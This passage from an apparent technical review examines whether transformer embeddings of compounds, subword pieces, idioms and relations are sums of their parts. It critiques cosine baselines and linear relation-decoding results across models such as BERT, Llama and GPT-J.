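Raw cosines also make the decline in SBERT's top layers look much larger than it is. The cosine drops abruptly from 0.94 in the fifth layer to 0.78 in the sixth and last. Guo and colleagues suggest that the top layers specialize in the task the model was trained for. But the shuffled cosine drops even more, from 0.83 to 0.49, so most of the fall reflects a smaller common mean. The rescaled score rises from 0.49 at the input to 0.66 in the fifth layer, then falls to 0.56 in the last. The share of combinations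 in the top five peaks at 66% in the fourth layer and ends at 59%, where it started.

Sums can also work poorly for embeddings that don't vary with context. For 278 words with several suffixes, such as "weightily", Guo and colleagues predicted the word2vec embedding from vectors for the root and the suffixes. The predictions were better than those made with shuffled labels, but their average cosine similarity with the actual embeddings was only 0.44.

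### Six ways to combine a compound's parts

Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, did embed the parts separately. They took 8,956 English compounds, such as "bookstore" and "hamstring", and tried to predict each compound's vector $w$ from the vectors $u$ and $v$ of its two words. They compared these functions:

- *Addition*: $u + v$.
- *Weighted addition*: $\alpha u + \beta v$, with the same two numbers for all compounds.
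- *Multiplication*: the product of $u$ and $v$, coordinate by coordinate.
- *Dilation*: $v$ stretched in the direction of $u$.
- *Ridge regression*: the best linear prediction of $w$ from all the coordinates of $u$ and $v$, with a penalty on large weights.
- *Neural network*: a small non-linear network with two hidden layers.

Multiplication failed completely. Ridge regression had the highest cosines, and the neural network matched it in BERT but scored lower elsewhere. Weighting and dilation performed almost the same as plain addition.

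The researchers also measured how much the distribution of cosines for the predictions differs from the distribution for random pairs of compounds. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical.

| Embedding model | Cosine, addition | Cosine, ridge | Separation, addition | Separation, ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.824 | 0.829 |
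| Mistral | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.829 | 0.831 |
| OpenAI Large | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.819 | 0.830 |
| BERT | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.289 | 0.501 |

With plain addition, BERT has the highest cosine, 0.89, but by far the lowest separation. Its random pairs have nearly as high a cosine as its predictions, so most of the 0.89 comes from the common mean. The OpenAI model has the lowest cosine, but its predictions score well above its random pairs.

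The separation scores can't show whether ridge regression is better than addition in the three newer models. The highest score in the study is 0.832. If the researchers took the square root of the divergence and used natural logarithms, as some standard software does, the maximum possible score is the square root of ln 2, or about 0.8326. The newer models would then all be close to the maximum with either function.

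The baseline is also a little too easy to beat, because it compares single compounds, while the prediction is a sum. If all vectors have length 1 and any two have a cosine of 0.8, the sum of two has a cosine of 0.84 with a third, even if the words are unrelated. This could explain part of BERT's separation, but hardly that of the newer models.

Ridge regression beats plain addition, and its success is evidence for additive structure because its prediction has the form $Pu + Qv + b$, with the same matrices $P$ and $Q$ for every compound. "Tooth" therefore contributes the same vector to "toothache" as to "toothbrush", though this vector differs from the embedding of "tooth" on its own. The neural network could model interactions between the two words but did no better than the regression. However, it may not have learned these interactions from only about 7,000 training compounds. Nagar and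 colleagues mention separate test data only for the neural network, so overfitting may also explain part of the regression's lead.

They then made up 10,000 compounds, such as "zoodough", and found that sums predicted their embeddings as well as those of real compounds (0.86 against 0.85 for Mistral). They infer that compositionality comes from the architecture, not the training data. The architecture may well contribute, since untrained CLIP encoders are also partly additive, but this experiment doesn't show it. All the models were trained, and a model can only use the pieces of a word that has never occurred. The architecture also can't be a sufficient explanation, because BERT is a transformer too and its sums predicted poorly.

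A further test used 300 literal phrases made of a colour and a noun, such as "red ball". In the Google and Mistral models, the vector for "red ball" was closer to the sum of the vectors for "red" and "ball" than to the vector for "color of ball is red". The longer phrase means much the same but adds other words, so the vectors depend on wording as well as meaning.

### Pieces of words, read apart and together

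Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, applied the idea to the pieces of a single word. A model's vocabulary often contains a word as one token along with shorter tokens that spell it, such as "limit", "li" and "mit". They took 3,432 such words and gave six language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters the whole word and each piece separately. At every layer they added the vectors of the two pieces, then looked for the rotation (possibly with a reflection) that best maps the sums $X$ onto the whole-word vectors $Y$:

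$$W^* = \arg\min_{W}\, \lVert WX - Y \rVert$$

They fitted the rotation on 2,745 words and used it to rotate the sums for the other 687. A prediction counted as correct only if the nearest whole-word vector belonged to the right word. A mean shared by all the vectors can't produce success on this test, because it doesn't distinguish one word from another. But rotation preserves the angles and distances between the sums, so success shows that the sums are arranged like the whole-word vectors, not that they equal them.

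Addition beat multiplication and absolute differences in every model. How well it worked fell into three patterns:

- In Aya Expanse and Gemma 2, sums matched whole words well from the first layer to the last.
- In Falcon and Qwen2.5, the match was good in early layers and weakened later.
- In Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, it was moderate for the input vectors and collapsed almost immediately afterwards.

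Versions of the models without instruction tuning gave the same patterns, so they arise in pretraining.

When Peng and colleagues fed in both pieces together and added the resulting vectors, the sums now matched whole words well in Llama's middle layers, and the other models improved too. They conclude that Aya and Gemma can form a word's vector from pieces encoded separately, whereas Llama has to process the pieces in the same context first.

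In Llama, context helps produce the match, but this isn't strictly additive structure. Llama is a causal decoder, so the hidden state of "li" is the same whether or not "mit" follows. All the improvement must come from the second piece, whose vector may already represent the whole word "limit". If so, "mit" would contribute a different vector after "li" than after "sum". The Aya and Gemma results are better evidence of fixed contributions, because neither piece's vector could depend on the other piece.

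Spelling may explain part of the match even there. The pieces "li" and "mit" don't have meanings that add up to "limit", yet sums for such words still aligned to some extent. Sums for words with meaningful parts, such as "prepared" or "hotpot", aligned better in all six models, so spelling is probably not the whole explanation. In every layer of every model, including Llama, a simple classifier could tell from the separately encoded sums whether a word had meaningful parts, so the sums kept this information even when they failed to align.

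### Idioms and non-literal compounds

Idioms are a problem for additive embeddings whatever the measurements show, because a vector for "gravy train" that is the sum of the vectors for "gravy" and "train" presumably misses the idiom's meaning. If a model handles both kinds of phrase well, its vectors for literal phrases should therefore be close to the sums of their parts, and its vectors for idioms should be further from them.

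In older models, how well the sum of the parts fits a phrase's embedding hardly depends on how far the phrase's meaning follows from its parts. Liu and Neubig matched each idiom with literal phrases of the same grammatical form and similar frequency, such as "sail under false colors" with "distribute among poor parishioners". Three people rated 1,001 of the phrases for how far the meaning follows from the parts. The correlation between these ratings and the fit of the sum ranged from −0.05 to 0.19. Idioms had a worse fit than their literal matches at most 60% of the time, where chance is 50%.

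In newer embedding models, the fit of the sum is somewhat more closely related to how predictable people rate a compound's meaning. For the compounds studied by Nagar and colleagues, the correlation between the two was 0.28 for Google's model, 0.23 for OpenAI's and 0.22 for Mistral's, against −0.11 for BERT. Even 0.28 means predictability accounts for only about 8% of the variation in fit. A good average fit is therefore weak evidence that a model builds a compound's meaning from its parts, because the fit is nearly as good when the meaning can't be built that way.

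Part of the weakness may come from how researchers extract the vectors. In *A Systematic Search for Compound Semantics in Pretrained BERT Architectures*, Miletic and Schulte im Walde (2023) note that BERT had been worse than static embeddings at predicting how compositional a noun compound is. They suspect that earlier work made poor use of the information BERT encodes.

Hidden states can also distinguish literal from non-literal compounds when a model's answers don't. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) used triplets like "coat", "trenchcoat" and "turncoat", where a trenchcoat is a coat but a turncoat isn't. Cosines between hidden states separated the two kinds of compound better than chance in every model family tested. Accuracy on direct questions ranged from 45% in Gemma 2 9B to 96% in CodeLlama 7B, and larger models were often less accurate.

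They also tested inferences that depend on how an adjective combines with its noun. For example, a red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant isn't a small animal. Linear classifiers predicted the right inference from the hidden states more often than chance, yet five of the twelve models scored exactly 33.33 when prompted for the answer. Giving the same answer to every question in a balanced yes/no test produces that score, so those models may have failed because of the task's format rather than an inability to combine meanings. The classifier results show that the hidden states contain the relevant information, but not that the models use it or that it takes the form of a sum.

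### Relations that are not simple shifts

The statement that Miles Davis plays the trumpet combines a subject with a relation. If the two combined by addition, "plays the instrument" would shift every musician's vector by the same amount to reach the instrument, like the step from "king" to "queen". Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested this mainly in GPT-J, a language model from 2021, with 47 relations. They compared a plain shift with a linear map from the subject's hidden state $s$ in a middle layer to the final state $o$ that determines the answer:

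$$o \approx \beta W s + b$$

They got the matrix $W$ from the model by calculating how small changes in $s$ affect $o$ and averaging over eight example subjects. This method tends to underestimate the size of the changes, so they corrected for it with the number $\beta$. They then checked whether the map gave the same first token as the full model for new subjects.

For 48% of the relations, the map matched the model on a majority of subjects. The plain shift did much worse, so these relations are more like Baroni and Zamparelli's adjective matrices than added vectors. No linear method worked well for some other relations. For a company's CEO, none matched the model more than 6% of the time, even though the researchers tested only facts that GPT-J got right. The model can evidently retrieve these facts, but not through a single linear map that works for all companies.

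Results are similarly uneven in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) found that the linear map's predictions matched the model's 87.5% of the time for a country's capital but 7.5% for a person's father. They suspected that a relation is easy to decode if the subject's vector already favours the answer before the relation is mentioned. To test this, they put the neutral prompt "is known for" after each subject and measured how highly the answer ranked in a linear readout of the subject's vector. Across 28 relations, this ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the linear map's success.

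The number of possible answers also matters. The map did better than the readout predicted for the gender of a name, which has two answers, and worse for fathers and mothers, who are different for nearly every person. High scores can also come from the constant $b$, just as high cosine similarities can come from the common mean. When asked where 91 people studied, OLMo began its answer with "University" for 54 of them, so a map that always produced "University" would agree with the model 59% of the time.
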